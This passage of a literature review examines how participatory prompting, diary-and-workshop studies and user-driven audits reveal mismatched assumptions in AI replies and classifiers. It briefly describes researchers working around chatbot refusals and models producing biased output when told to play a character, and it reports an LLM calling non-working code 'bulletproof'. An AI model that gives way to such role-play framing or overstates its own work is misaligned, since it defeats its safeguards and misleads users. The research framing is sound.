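Most of these findings do not concern hidden assumptions. Designers can learn from findings about saving time, learning to use a pivot table, preferring a bar chart to a pie chart and tiring of checking sources, but these need not involve any assumption about the user in a reply. An invented function is an error, and so is Bing Chat's use of a literary framework on the wrong story. The table lists some findings that do concern assumptions.

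| What happened | The assumption | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot participants thought of short, search-style queries | A few keywords tell the system enough | The participant's idea of the system |
| A software engineer decided to avoid "MSFT" as a name for Microsoft | Abbreviations cause misunderstandings | The participant's idea of the system |
| A computer scientist received an answer suited to another country | The user lives there | The reply |
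| A history student asked for a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and the first reply did not mention that he owned slaves | A biography can leave this out | The reply |
| The anthropology candidate received advice on thematic analysis | Their data suit this method | The reply |
| A data analyst received suggestions they already knew | The user is new to the subject | The reply |

The participants' ideas about the system are the better documented kind. When a reply disappointed them, people usually guessed at a cause and changed their next prompt accordingly. Drosos and colleagues call these guesses folk theories. Because the output varies anyway, the next reply may well improve by chance and seem to confirm the guess. After Bing Chat made up material, the software engineer who avoided abbreviations also concluded that it could not index copyrighted books. This may have been true, but nothing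 in the session tested it. The engineer had found a sensible explanation for the reply, much as Garfinkel's students did for their counsellor's random answers.

A computer science student's session could be read in the same way. The student asked for a column showing which platforms each AI model supported, and gave iOS and Android as examples. Bing Chat listed types of processor instead, and the student decided that this was what the column should have listed all along. Drosos and colleagues present this as a useful tolerance for imprecise requests. The student knew the subject and may have been right, in which case the reply corrected a mistaken assumption in the request. The student may instead have rationalized accepting an answer to a different question. The published description is too brief to tell which happened.

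Participants mentioned the replies' assumptions about users only in passing, though some of the examples are striking. The history student noticed the gap in the Jefferson biography because they knew what should be there, and suggested using AI to explore "what kind of information is being omitted". The computer scientist got an answer for the wrong country, an early, single instance of a pattern that Wang and Suresh, and Okite and colleagues, later measured in much newer models. More troublingly, the computer scientist concluded that they should "be even more specific" about their location, as if the mistake had been theirs.

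Other participants reacted similarly. One said they would be annoyed at themselves for writing the prompt badly, and another thought they had communicated "wrongly". This reaction can be useful, since a better prompt often does fix the answer. But someone who blames their own wording has no reason to report that the system assumed the wrong country. The session itself may encourage this self-blame, because a person who spends half an hour watching an expert improve their requests could easily conclude that good wording is their responsibility.

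Drosos and colleagues argue that having a researcher and participant work out a prompt together reveals the differences and similarities between "users' and technologists' assumptions, methods, and success criteria". They see the researcher's involvement as a source of evidence, though some would call it a bias.

The study supports the claim about methods. Working with the researcher let a consultant compare the researcher's prompts with their own, which they couldn't have done if they had prompted alone. The consultant described the researcher's prompts as more specific and direct, and their own as "too general".

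The evidence on success criteria is more mixed. The researchers chose long replies to give people more to discuss, but the same consultant felt overloaded and had expected a table. A software engineer kept asking for shorter code until a 15-line function was down to 3 lines. Another participant was glad to get more than two sentences, so the users disagreed with one another as well as with the researchers.

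The evidence is weakest on whether the sessions uncover assumptions. The clearest examples of technologists' assumptions come from the pilot, where the researchers learned that they had misjudged participants' vocabulary and the value of short replies, but almost any pilot study might have shown them this. In the main study, two researchers sorted participants' remarks using an existing model of how analysts work and a model of how people pursue goals with AI, neither of which has a category specifically for assumptions. The study also had no comparison sessions in which people prompted alone, so it cannot show that working on prompts together revealed anything that watching or interviewing participants would have missed.

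The researcher and the participant can also overlook the same assumption. The consultant wanted to divide people aged 18 to 35 into Generations X, Y and Z. By the usual definition, Generation X ends with births in about 1980, so its youngest members were over 40 by the time of the session and that category would have been empty. The researcher included the request unchanged in the first prompt. Drosos and colleagues don't mention the problem or say whether Bing Chat pointed it out.

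### How much the researcher shapes a session

Drosos and colleagues had hoped to stay neutral and fairly passive. But many participants found it hard to imagine what to ask Bing Chat or how to follow up, so the researchers suggested next steps and pointed to parts of the output. When a researcher has pointed to a line, the participant's comment on it doesn't show that they would have noticed it themselves.

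The script contains one safeguard against too much steering. A researcher may propose the next request, but not two turns in a row. They can also present a proposal as something to disagree with, by saying how they would continue and asking what the participant would have done instead. The safeguard is sensible but limited, because in a five-turn session the researcher could still propose the second and fourth requests. It also covers only the choice of the next request, so the researcher may still add facts, formats and a preference for spreadsheets during the rewriting in step two of every turn.

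Drosos and colleagues recommend that researchers plan how active they will be and document how active they were, so that others can take this into account. They describe the range of their own interventions but do not report how often each kind occurred. It would help to record, for every turn, the participant's spoken request, the prompt the researcher sent and who proposed it. Readers could then see whether an assumption in the reply traced back to something the researcher had written.

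Such a record still would not show what the participant would have typed alone. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not clearly show where prompting without help would go wrong. To address this, they ask participants how they would have changed a prompt, but participants answer after seeing the researcher's version. Drosos and colleagues add that nobody has an expert beside them during real work, so the more a researcher helps, the less the session resembles ordinary use.

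Two other study designs keep this evidence. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), which studies an interface that flags manipulative tactics in AI replies, the moderator stayed silent while the participant exchanged five to ten messages with an assistant. The two then went through the transcript together. The moderator first asked what the participant thought the assistant had been trying to achieve, then stopped at particular moments, such as the first flag, to ask what the participant had thought and done. This design leaves the participant's prompts as they wrote them, but the researchers assigned the topic, and participants had to recall their thoughts after the conversation.

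*Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025) recorded people's own prompts on a larger scale. After watching an introductory video about AI, 107 participants each had three conversations with ChatGPT, received training in one of three sets of prompting guidelines, and then had three more conversations. The 642 conversations contain 4,536 messages. Researchers can compare what people wrote before and after the training, but with only the messages, they can't ask someone why they left out a fact.

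Participatory prompting could borrow from both. The participant would type the first request unaided and discuss the reply before the researcher offered a rewritten request. Anything the researcher added might have been left to assumption in the first reply, but confirming that would take repeated runs.

Other researchers would have trouble repeating the sessions. The prompting strategies depend on the judgment of the people who devised them, and despite four weeks of preparation, the researchers had to improvise a good deal. Every participant had a different task, so nobody knows whether a second person with the same task would have had the same difficulty. Drosos and colleagues accept this in exchange for a wide range of realistic problems, which is reasonable when the aim is to discover possibilities. But fifteen sessions with different tasks can only show that an assumption occurs, not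 how common it is.

Bing Chat did not let users edit an earlier request, so they had to enter a revised version in the same conversation, where the first attempt could influence the new reply. They could instead start a new conversation and retype everything, but the replies would still come out differently. Microsoft has since renamed the product Copilot and changed the models behind it, so the sessions cannot be repeated exactly.

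### Later uses

Later studies that use the method by name seem to be rare. Scott, Vanukuru and colleagues (2025) applied it to workplace meetings in *What Does Success Look Like?*. Two of them also worked on the study by Drosos and colleagues, so this is not an independent trial. They built a Meeting Purpose Assistant, a chatbot that asks people what an upcoming meeting is for, what would count as success and what might get in the way. Eighteen employees of a global technology company first gave details of three meetings in a survey, then discussed those meetings with the assistant in the session. A researcher fixed technical problems and asked participants to explain more of their reasoning, a role closer to the guide than to the relay.

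Another difference is that the AI asks the questions and the participant answers them. The assumptions that come to light are mainly the participant's own. Scott and colleagues note that the purpose of a meeting often stays implicit, and report that participants clarified purposes, changed their perspective and in some cases proposed different plans. The designers openly assumed that all meetings may benefit from some reflection beforehand. They also looked for barriers, and participants described social, technical and time-related obstacles to using the assistant.

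Scott and colleagues also added a follow-up survey after the meetings. The earlier protocol ended with an interview in the same hour, when participants could say only whether a reply looked useful. Some misaligned assumptions, like those in the market trader's budget, may appear only when a person acts on the answer. The survey takes little effort and could catch them, although its results will depend on what people remember and whether they connect a problem to the AI's answer.

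*Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026) describes a related approach under the older name of participatory design. Creators with different kinds of expertise first used generative AI tools during observations and interviews, which gave them a concrete idea of how such tools could affect their joint work. They then designed new concepts using cards that described AI functions, some of which the tools they had tried didn't offer. According to the paper, the cards led to broader and more innovative ideas. The cards also brought back some of the speculation that Sarkar and colleagues wanted to avoid, though by then the participants had real replies to compare it with.

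Sarkar and colleagues asked whether AI could take over part of the researcher's work. Penn State's *Prompt coaching tool raises user awareness of bias in generative AI systems* describes a partial attempt. Researchers at Penn State and Oregon State University built a coaching tool into a text-to-image application. It helped participants identify bias in AI systems and write prompts for more inclusive images. Such software could reach far more people than a researcher could meet with. But a tool designed around inclusive images would probably not include a question about how often a trader is paid. Sarkar and colleagues doubted that an AI helper would ask about a person's motives and experience, because the answers are valuable to a researcher but may not improve the prompt.

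## How do workshops trace a misaligned answer to the value at stake?

People in a participatory prompting session react to a reply in front of a researcher who has usually helped write the prompt. Arzberger and colleagues instead started with replies that people had received on their own during normal work, then brought them together to discuss why the replies had bothered them. The researchers were looking for situated values, which are things that matter to a person in a particular context, rather than general principles such as fairness. The Nairobi market trader's wish to get through a bad week without borrowing is a situated value.

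The study concerned LLMs used as research assistants to review literature, draft text and generate ideas. Their replies contain assumptions about what counts as evidence and who counts as an authority, and academic fields disagree about both. Twelve researchers took part, some new to using LLMs for research and some expert. They met in four groups of three for about three hours each, with one group in person and the others online. Most groups combined researchers from neighbouring fields so that they would share a vocabulary.

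### Two weeks of diary entries

Two weeks before the workshop, participants received a digital form called a misalignment diary. Whenever an LLM's response did not fit the situation, they filled in four fields:

1. Initial prompting: the aim of the request and the reason for it.
2. Misaligned response: how the reply differed from the one they had hoped for.
3. Intuitive intervention: their first attempt to put it right, if they made one.
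4. Final outcome: whether the attempt succeeded.

They could add screenshots, notes and reflections. The first field is especially useful for finding assumptions because it records the user's purpose, which people often leave out of the prompt. If a screenshot shows the prompt, a reader can compare it with the purpose and see what the system had to fill in. But no field records the assumptions behind the reply, so someone has to work them out afterwards.

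One participant in the study, P6, asked for publications on movements against slavery. P6 described the prompt as very broad, "yet a great majority of the material generated was from the American context".

P7 asked an LLM for advice on a research design, including distress protocols, which are the procedures a researcher follows when a participant becomes upset. The study would use a lived experience approach, which draws on people's first-hand knowledge of a condition. P7 said the LLM suggested that excluding people in the middle of a mental health crisis would conflict with this approach because the study would avoid certain experiences.

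P6's account shows that a broad request produced mostly American material, but it doesn't establish why. The model plausibly treated slavery as an American subject, given the US defaults that Wang and Suresh measured. But English-language scholarship may also contain more work on the United States than on Brazil or Haiti, and the model may have reproduced that imbalance.

P7's account supports a stronger inference, because the suggestion makes sense only if a study of lived experience is incomplete without people at their worst moments. But P7 was summarizing the reply and may have left out qualifications.

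### From the incident to the value

At the start of the workshop, each participant describes two diary entries to the group and says why they mattered. Participants then think alone about what the incidents reveal about the AI's behaviour and compare their interpretations. The facilitators guide them through three questions: what happened, why it mattered, and what was at stake (the situated value).

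Facilitators explain that values are principles, commitments and qualities that matter in a participant's work and that AI should respect. These include wanting to think "critically, creatively", but not preferring blue to brown. Facilitators provide no list of values, because a list would suggest answers and make it harder for people to name something specific to their situation.

A list of values could hide who was at risk in P7's case. AI developers often describe their aims as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and a participant with those three words on a card would probably classify the advice about distress under harmlessness. That would be accurate, but it would leave out that the people at risk were the subjects of P7's research, who might never use the LLM themselves.

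Even without the list, facilitators can influence which values participants name. Participants later named critical self-reflection as a value, after the facilitators had given thinking critically as an example. Researchers may well have named it anyway, but the study cannot rule out that the example influenced them.

Next, the group clusters its incidents, either by the value at risk or by what put it at risk, and chooses one form of misalignment for the rest of the workshop. This keeps the three-hour session manageable, but the group can leave out a problem that mattered to only one person.

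P7's group prioritised human care and reflexivity, which in research means examining one's own part in a study. Both values fit the advice about distress, although the whole group chose them and drew on other incidents too. Arzberger and colleagues do not say which value was at stake for P6. Participants named both diversity and accuracy, and either would fit, but only P6 could say which was the problem. If it was diversity, the reply should have covered more countries, whereas if it was accuracy, a mostly American list might have been acceptable with a clear label.

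### From the value to an interface

The group then turns its chosen problem into an alignment goal by completing a sentence about what it wants an LLM to let its members do and what the interactions should be like. P7's group wanted to work with vulnerable people "carefully and responsibly", in interactions that were nuanced and in which the researchers were reflexive. The group was asking for help with its own judgment, whereas a developer who saw only the diary entry might have concluded that the model needed a rule against such advice.

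Each participant then picks two or three images that express how working towards this goal would feel. The facilitators use images because people asked to improve an AI system tend to suggest better prompts or technical fixes, and because some relationships are easier to picture than to describe. P7 chose goat herding, explaining that goats are less obedient than sheep and that, as a task becomes larger or more complex, a few "rogue" answers can make the whole system fail. P7 wanted clearer signals of how rogue the goats might be, what provokes them and how much expertise it takes to manage them.

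The group annotates the images with words for actions and qualities, such as "guiding" or "questioning". Finally, each person designs an interface on an empty canvas, using supplied buttons, sliders, monitors and other elements. P7's interface would display the model's epistemological or ontological commitments, meaning what it treats as knowledge and as real. This might have revealed that the advice relied on one contestable idea of lived experience research.

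By this point the connection to the incident is loose. Goat herding is about unpredictability, but the advice on distress was bad because it could hurt people, and a perfectly predictable system could give the same advice every time. The display would also need a more reliable source than the LLM's own account of its commitments.

There are fewer steps to trace from P6's request. P6 proposed filters for publication dates, languages and disciplines. A language filter might bring in Portuguese or French scholarship on slavery, but none of the three addresses geography directly. Another participant, P5, addressed it more directly by proposing a world map that would show where an answer's material came from, including any bias towards the United States, and a compass for changing the focus. If the participants' numbers follow the order of the groups, P5 and P6 were both in the group whose goal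 was to account for multiple perspectives. The map may therefore have been a response to P6's complaint, but the published account does not establish this.

These gaps reflect a difficulty participants had too. Arzberger and colleagues acknowledge that participants often struggled to connect misaligned interactions with values, goals, actions and interface designs, and that the broad definition of misalignment made this harder.

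### What the participants found misaligned

Many diary entries described plain failures, such as LLMs inventing authors, quotations and links, or garbling the information in a figure. P8 reported a subtler invention, an idea that was not part of the theory under discussion but still fitted the evidence. Other entries were about what LLMs were like to work with. ChatGPT gave P3 code fixes that it called bulletproof but that did not work. P11 spent longer prompting for a drawing than it would have taken to draw it.

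The entries that Arzberger and colleagues group under narrowed interpretations and epistemic distortions (distortions of what counts as good knowledge) come closest to misaligned assumptions. These include the cases of P6 and P7, as well as P8's complaint that answers sometimes read like Wikipedia because they did not refer to the primary literature behind a theory. A student who wanted a quick introduction might have been content with the same answer.

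A few participants reported satisfactory results and credited careful prompting at the start. They may be right, since a detailed prompt leaves less to assume, but they may also have missed something.

Most people who tried to fix a problem rewrote the prompt, adding examples, articles or authors' names. P12 added "a bit of angry wording". P3 found that generating a scenario in a new session reduced contradictions, possibly because earlier material no longer affected the reply. The diary's last field records such successes, though some may have been due to chance. P7 knew no prompt engineering tricks and "wasn't really interested to learn". That attitude is healthier than blaming oneself for bad answers, as some participants in the study by Drosos and colleagues did.

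Participants repeatedly named scientific integrity and the reliability of research as values at risk. They named accuracy, replicability, intellectual humility and confidence in one's own knowledge less often. Some values, such as sustainability, respect and human care, apply beyond research. Participants often wanted the model to have one quality, such as transparency, to support another in people, such as integrity. One group also discussed how to trade off reliability against sustainability.

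Several of these values are no more specific than fairness. Almost any of the diary entries could lead to "transparency", and a designer who received only that word would not know what to change. Most of the useful detail is in the incident and the participant's reason for objecting to it, so a record of the workshop should include both alongside the value.

### Adjusting, understanding and not using the system

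The four groups arrived at different goals and imagined different parts for themselves.

| Group and fields | What they wanted an LLM to support | What they imagined doing |
|---|---|---|
| 1: AI, including AI and human behaviour | Reliable research, with reflection on whether replies match the user's requirements and intentions | Clarifying requests and calibrating the model |
| 2: Human-computer interaction, design, humanities | Accurate answers that account for multiple perspectives | Reworking outputs as raw material, as in a collage |
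| 3: Communication studies, human-computer interaction | Careful work with vulnerable people | Reflecting, and withdrawing where necessary |
| 4: Human-computer interaction, humanities | Reliable and sustainable research, with honesty about the model's limits | Limiting their own use and sharing experience |

Arzberger and colleagues derive four roles from these ideas. A calibrator adjusts the model, a sense-maker tries to understand its behaviour, a boundary setter decides when to use it, and a community steward works with others on shared habits.

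Participants most often wanted ways to make adjustments, and many of their interface ideas were meant for this. P2 wanted to mark replies as understood or misunderstood, and also proposed a button for rudely telling the model to be quiet. P9 wanted sliders for trading one value against another. The participants' kit included sliders and buttons, so the popularity of these controls is weak evidence of what people would have asked for unprompted.

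The wish to withdraw is more surprising, because the exercise encouraged the opposite. The alignment goal begins "We want an LLM", yet several groups treated not using one as a legitimate response, with verbs such as "discarding" and "moving away". Group 3 described withdrawal as a choice that followed from its values. P12 proposed daily limits on use, and P11 proposed a guide that would prompt people to consider when the model was likely to be useful. In P7's case, withdrawal could mean taking the question about distress to a colleague or an ethics board. A company that studied only how people edit their prompts would miss this option, because people who withdraw stop sending prompts.

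### Limits of the workshop study

Arzberger and colleagues recruited participants through their personal academic networks. Seven of the twelve worked in AI or human-computer interaction, where people already discuss bias towards the United States and the need for transparency, so they were well prepared to recognise such problems and name a value. The researchers add that their own understanding of values comes mainly from academic work, which may make them less sensitive to people who express values in other ways. For example, a market trader might explain what is wrong with a budget by telling a story about last month, and a facilitator would need to recognise the value in the story.

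The groups' composition has a similar effect. People from neighbouring fields understand each other quickly but may share an assumption that someone from another field would question.

The analysis relied mainly on diaries, written reflections and designs. The researchers recorded and transcribed every session but consulted the transcripts selectively, to clarify the other material. They justify this by saying that participants made the diaries, reflections and designs specifically to express their views, but concede that the approach may underrepresent how people interacted. This is a serious loss for tracing values, because the group settles on a shared problem through discussion, and the transcripts would show who first suggested "human care", whether a facilitator had encouraged it and whether anyone objected.

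Two researchers sorted the material separately and then discussed their interpretations. They chose not to calculate how often they agreed because, in their approach, differences in interpretation are informative. This fits an exploratory aim but leaves open whether another team would find the same values in the same diaries.

Many of the proposals also remained abstract. P10 imagined a monolith displaying the environmental impact of everyone's LLM use, but this idea leaves open what a user could do differently. The researchers report that participants found the interface exercise harder than the earlier ones, which is understandable because most of them did not design software.

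Most importantly, nobody tested whether any of the proposals improves an output. Arzberger and colleagues argue that the technical parts already exist. A slider could add to or subtract from a direction in the model's internal numbers, much as Cheng and colleagues did to weaken "seeking validation", and a filter could choose among several candidate replies. They also warn that controls with no real effect on the model would be "performative rather than effective". A small first test could give P7's request to a model with and without the proposed display, then have researchers who work with vulnerable people judge what users decide to do. This would show whether the display works. Checking the assumption behind the original reply would require repeated runs with controlled changes to the prompt.

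### Haxvig's plan to question ChatGPT with activists

Arzberger and colleagues let participants bring any kind of mismatch. In *Exploring Large Language Model Interfaces Through Critical and Participatory Design*, Haxvig (2023) limited the subject in advance to how ChatGPT portrays gender equality and LGBTQ+ rights. Haxvig, a doctoral researcher at the University of Trento, proposed working with feminist and queer activists, starting with local groups.

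Focus groups would first provide real situations, which Haxvig would turn into two vignettes, or short scene descriptions. ChatGPT would then describe each scene from three viewpoints, with three prompt wordings for each viewpoint, giving 18 outputs. Haxvig would interpret these using feminist and queer theory, then show them to the participants, who would interpret them from experience. She also planned an open workshop where activists could raise their own concerns and shape the research agenda, followed by sessions in which they would explore ChatGPT, think aloud and debate its replies.

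This plan improves on a diary by varying the prompt deliberately and producing two interpretations of the same text, so a reader could see where theory and experience disagree. But each combination of vignette, wording and viewpoint would run only once, so a difference between two viewpoints could be due to chance.

Haxvig described the method as interviewing the model. She wanted to get past its stock refusals to the "core systematic ideologies" encoded in it. But a reply that appears only after someone works around a refusal may be unlike anything ordinary users see, even if it reveals something about the model.

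*Concerns on Bias in Large Language Models when Creating Synthetic Personae* (Haxvig, 2024) reports the next published step, pilot tests that Haxvig ran without activists on several commercial chatbots and openly available models of the time. When asked directly, most models produced statements that they might be biased, and their answers did not differ significantly. Some refused to give illegal instructions but still produced racially biased or gender-biased output when told to play a particular character. The same prompt had different effects on different models, so a single interview script may not work for all of them. Haxvig also worried that a model might get out of control in front of workshop participants.

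At that stage the vignettes were still to come. The plan now also included a workshop in which LLMs playing characters would be "non-human participants". A model playing an activist produces its own portrayal of one, which could be revealing as an output but cannot replace an activist's judgment of it. No report of the planned workshops with activists appears to have followed, so her central idea remains untested.

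In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (2025), queer artists examined image generators in workshops. One participant tried 24 times to generate pictures of "intimacy" with OpenAI's DALL-E 3, and its moderation system blocked five of the attempts. The artist laid the pictures over a photograph of two men kissing at a protest and left gaps for the blocked ones. The repeated attempts give a rough idea of how often the system blocks such requests, which a single diary entry cannot. The gaps do not show why the system blocked those requests, and a general filter for sexual content could also have blocked them.

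*Transphobia is in the Eye of the Prompter* supports Haxvig's reason for involving activists. Its researchers drew on their own knowledge of the trans community to interpret how two LLMs answered real questions from the website Quora. Some replies were supportive, even to some very hostile questions, and some were openly transphobic, but anti-trans sentiment was often so subtle that recognising it took deep knowledge of the community. In an interview with Northeastern Global News (2026), the researcher DeVito discussed what appears to be the same study, carried out in late 2023, and said that LLMs still largely try to present both sides of every complex issue. DeVito objects that this gives users the false impression that the science on gender-affirming care is unsettled, though a developer may regard it as neutral.

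Haxvig's wish to let activists shape the agenda also has a parallel in research on audits. *Bound by the Bounty* (2023) describes a workshop in which queer participants criticised and redesigned bias bounties, schemes that invite people to find and assess harms in AI systems. The paper argues that such schemes had neglected to ask marginalised communities what they wanted from an audit.

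## How do users audit a system, and what have they found?

Users who audit a system can change one detail and try again, which helps them tell a recurring assumption from an accident, while workshop participants usually have only one reply to interpret. Much of the research on user audits is about search engines, image cropping and comment moderation from before LLMs were in everyday use. The faults users found in those systems may be gone, but people testing a chatbot can still use the same strategies and make the same mistakes.

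### Audits that nobody organised

Users tested systems on their own initiative before researchers built tools to help them. In *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) use the title phrase to mean users noticing, questioning or investigating a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. They collected 15 cases from news reports and social media. In one, a computer engineer noticed that Google Translate translated the Persian for "condolences" as "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. Other users then tried their own examples and found the same fault for other nations.

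The best-known user audit began in September 2020, when a researcher named Madland tweeted about a Black colleague whom Zoom had erased from a video call because its software did not recognise his face. Madland's screenshot showed the two men side by side, but Twitter's preview showed only Madland, whose skin is lighter. Twitter cropped pictures automatically to fit its previews, using a neural network to estimate which part people were most likely to look at and centring the preview there.

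Madland suspected that skin colour was the reason. He posted the picture again with the men's positions reversed, and the preview still contained only him, so the software was not simply favouring one side. Another user made a long picture with the white senator Mitch McConnell at one end and Barack Obama at the other, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was at. Someone then swapped the men's ties to test whether the software preferred the red of McConnell's, and McConnell appeared again. Users also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and some tried cartoon characters and dogs. An engineering team lead at Twitter explained in the discussion that the cropping did not use facial recognition.

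Few of these users knew much about the algorithm, yet they were running controlled comparisons. They used each new picture to test a proposed explanation and posted the results publicly, so others could object. But two photographs of politicians differ in more than skin colour and ties, and people probably shared the most striking results most often. The tests were good evidence that Twitter had a problem, but users could not tell from them how often it occurred.

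Twitter said it had tested its cropping service for bias before using it. According to Shen and colleagues, the tests failed because people used the service in ways the team had not anticipated. After wide press coverage, the company committed to relying less on machine learning for cropping and giving users more control.

Public attention is not a reliable guide to which problems are real. In January 2019, a user had pointed out that the same cropping software cut off both women's heads in a news site's picture but none of the men's. Hardly anyone joined in, and little testing followed. Shen and colleagues consider several explanations, including greater awareness of racial justice in 2020, but do not settle on one.

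For years, small business owners accused the review site Yelp of hiding favourable reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's own forum, and almost 700 lawsuits followed, none of them successful. The owners could see that reviews had disappeared, but they could not vary one possible cause while holding the others constant. Guests on Booking.com had an easier task because they controlled every input and knew what the score should have been. Some gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category and received a total of 2.5 out of 10. They tried other combinations and confirmed that the score went no lower. The audit attracted little publicity, but Booking.com later reduced the minimum to 1.

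Researchers contributed little to these audits as they happened and mostly reconstructed them afterwards. Because Shen and colleagues searched the news and social media, they were likely to find audits that had already attracted attention. Experts also started some of the audits. Latanya Sweeney, a professor of government and technology, came across an advertisement linking her name to an arrest record and then tested many names systematically.

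Shen and colleagues suggest that experts could help by offering testing tools or ruling out impossible explanations, although an expert who takes over may discourage everyone else. They also propose dividing the work among users. Some would look for problems, others would test how far a problem extends or publicise it, and "synthesizers" would summarise the evidence so far. None of the four cases they analysed in depth had synthesizers, and users had trouble keeping track of one another's findings. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023) adds that a company can also hire a crowd to test its system, so users need not be outsiders.

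### How people search for harmful behaviour

Accounts of famous audits leave out most of the searches that found nothing. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) studied how 23 people look for problems, using interviews, diaries and, for some, a group workshop. They first invited people from marginalised groups and then filled gaps in the sample. The sample still had twice as many women as men, and nobody who volunteered called themselves very conservative.

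In the interview, each participant used Google Images for about an hour while thinking aloud. The researchers first asked them to find pictures of a librarian, a thug, one person nagging another, a beautiful woman and a wedding. The researchers chose these topics because they expected the results to contain stereotypes, such as mostly Western weddings, but participants chose their own search words and judged the results themselves. Participants then invented new searches they thought might produce harmful results.

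For the next 14 days, participants recorded possible cases from any online system they used. With each report, they included a screenshot and explained how they had found the case, why it might be harmful and to whom. Twenty-two people sent 160 reports, 74 from ordinary use and 86 from deliberate searching. Participants received $5 for each of their first six reports but sent just over seven on average, which suggests that money was not their only motive.

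The researchers had encouraged people to submit cases they were unsure about, and only 77 of the 160 reports described an issue as both harmful and connected with an algorithm. Even those 77 were the participants' own judgments, which nobody had checked by repeating the searches.

Some participants got ideas for searches from the interface. When one typed "nagging", Google repeatedly suggested "wife". Others started from a bias they already knew about. A computer science student expected a search for computer scientists to return mostly men, and another participant looked up maids after thinking of *The Help*, a film about Black women who work as maids.

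Fourteen participants interpreted results by comparing them. One followed "good neighborhood" with "bad neighborhood" and looked at how the pictures differed. Others tried "man nagging" and "men nagging other men" but still got no pictures of men nagging. These failed attempts are more informative than the first search because they show that the stereotype did not depend on one choice of words.

### The part played by personal experience

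Seventeen participants drew on their own background, on people they knew or on the media. An Indian participant could say immediately that the wedding pictures did not represent weddings in India. A participant who described herself as plus-size noticed the narrow range of bodies in pictures of "a group of people". Someone with a Black partner objected to the pictures of thugs, most of which showed Black men.

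Users' experience helped them recognize how outputs could mislead people, as well as which groups were missing. In one workshop, participants discussed a search for "person with disability" that had returned mainly pictures of people with canes and wheelchairs. One participant, whose family included an autistic child, described searching the web for symptoms before the diagnosis. Pictures that equate disability with visible disability could mislead a family in that position. A researcher might have noticed the wheelchairs without thinking of this use.

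DeVos and colleagues suggest matching auditors to problems they have experience of. This seems sensible, but experience can also mislead people. Some participants searched for a term because they expected a bias, found little or no evidence of it and still concluded they had been right. Others changed their minds, including one who expected pictures of cooking to show mostly women but decided, after looking, that the pictures did not fit the stereotype.

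People also disagreed about similar results. One participant thought that every race was represented in the pictures of beautiful women, while another saw nobody with a different skin tone. When people found one or two pictures of a minority group, some concluded that the results were inclusive and others that the group was badly underrepresented. One participant saw no harmful bias in a page of women wearing make-up because she believed that women should wear it.

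Search results could change what people took to be normal. After seeing many women and few men in one set of pictures, a participant guessed that the field was "a predominantly women's field". Seven participants reasoned this way, assuming the results were probably accurate and drawing conclusions about the world from them. An audit becomes circular if the user has no other source of information about what the output should contain.

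In four workshops, groups of three to five people examined selected reports from the diaries. They chose one report at a time and expanded it for someone who might be able to act on it. Group discussion was most useful for finding what a report lacked. When one group considered whether YouTube favoured videos aimed at male game developers, they wanted to know the user's age, gender and search history, and whether the user had personalised advertising or was using a private browser window. In another group, someone suspected that pictures of earrings on white women had come from a company's advertisement, in which case Google's search ranking might have played no part in the result.

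DeVos and colleagues guided their participants more than Twitter's users would have let an outsider guide them. They defined harmful behaviour for participants, supplied the first five searches and gave the workshops a template for their reports. They acknowledge that their examples may explain why so many participants focused on stereotypes and misrepresentation.

They also acknowledge that Google Images makes comparison unusually easy, because it displays many pictures in a grid. One participant didn't notice that the weddings were Western until seeing a single picture from another culture. A chatbot gives one answer at a time, so an auditor has to ask repeatedly to get a set of answers to compare.

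### IndieLabel: predicting what one user would say

In *End-User Audits*, Lam, Gordon and colleagues (2022) presented IndieLabel, a tool that helps users find the few comments a moderation system has misjudged without reading thousands. It uses a small number of a person's judgments to predict the rest. The researchers tested it on the Perspective API, a widely used classifier that scores how toxic a comment is. Publishers such as *The New York Times* have used these scores to send comments to human moderators, label them or reject them automatically.

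Stanford HAI's *A DIY Approach to Algorithmic Audits* (2022) describes the process:

1. The user rates about 20 comments on a five-point scale from "not at all toxic" to "extremely toxic". The sample covers the full range, with extra comments near the boundary between toxic and non-toxic.
2. In about 30 seconds, the tool trains a model to predict how the user would rate a much larger set. The user can rate more comments to improve it.
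3. The user picks a topic from a menu or defines one with a list of related words.
4. The tool draws a histogram of comments on that topic, highlighting where the predicted ratings agree or disagree with Perspective's.
5. The user reads the comments, selects examples and explains in a report for the developer why Perspective's verdict is wrong.

The second step relies on collaborative filtering, which online shops also use to guess what a customer will like from the choices of similar customers. Here the model compares the user with the raters who labelled Perspective's training data. Lam and colleagues used a version of the data that keeps each rater's labels separate, whereas an average would have hidden the differences between raters. If the raters who agree with a user about the first 20 comments also consider another comment harmless, the model will tend to predict that the user would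 too.

Most tests of a classifier use one set of labels as the standard for everyone. IndieLabel instead uses the individual user as the standard and shows where the classifier, Perspective, departs from it. Each disagreement suggests that Perspective may suit that user poorly, and the user has to read the comments to decide whether it does.

Lam and colleagues had 17 people without technical training try the tool. An audit of several topics took about half an hour. Participants found problems that earlier expert audits had identified, and others that Lam and colleagues call "previously underreported". Perspective gave low scores to veiled forms of hate that perpetuate stigma, and high scores to slurs that marginalised communities have reclaimed. Participants also found that it flagged too many comments on sensitive subjects such as race and sexual assault.

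The word "underreported" is accurate because experts already knew about some of this. The Stanford Daily's *‘People will always disagree’* reports that researchers from the Alan Turing Institute and Oxford tested four hate speech detectors, two academic and two commercial, and found that all four had difficulty with reclaimed slurs. IndieLabel's users could add the reason a particular comment was acceptable to the people it concerned.

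Participants did not always agree on that. On a slur for people with intellectual disabilities, some objected only to its use as an insult, while others wanted the word removed altogether. Such differences are common. Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people for *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely to call a random comment toxic. Differences also exist within communities. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, annotators' decisions to report a text as hate speech were linked to whether the slur was derogatory and whether the writer was using it about themselves.

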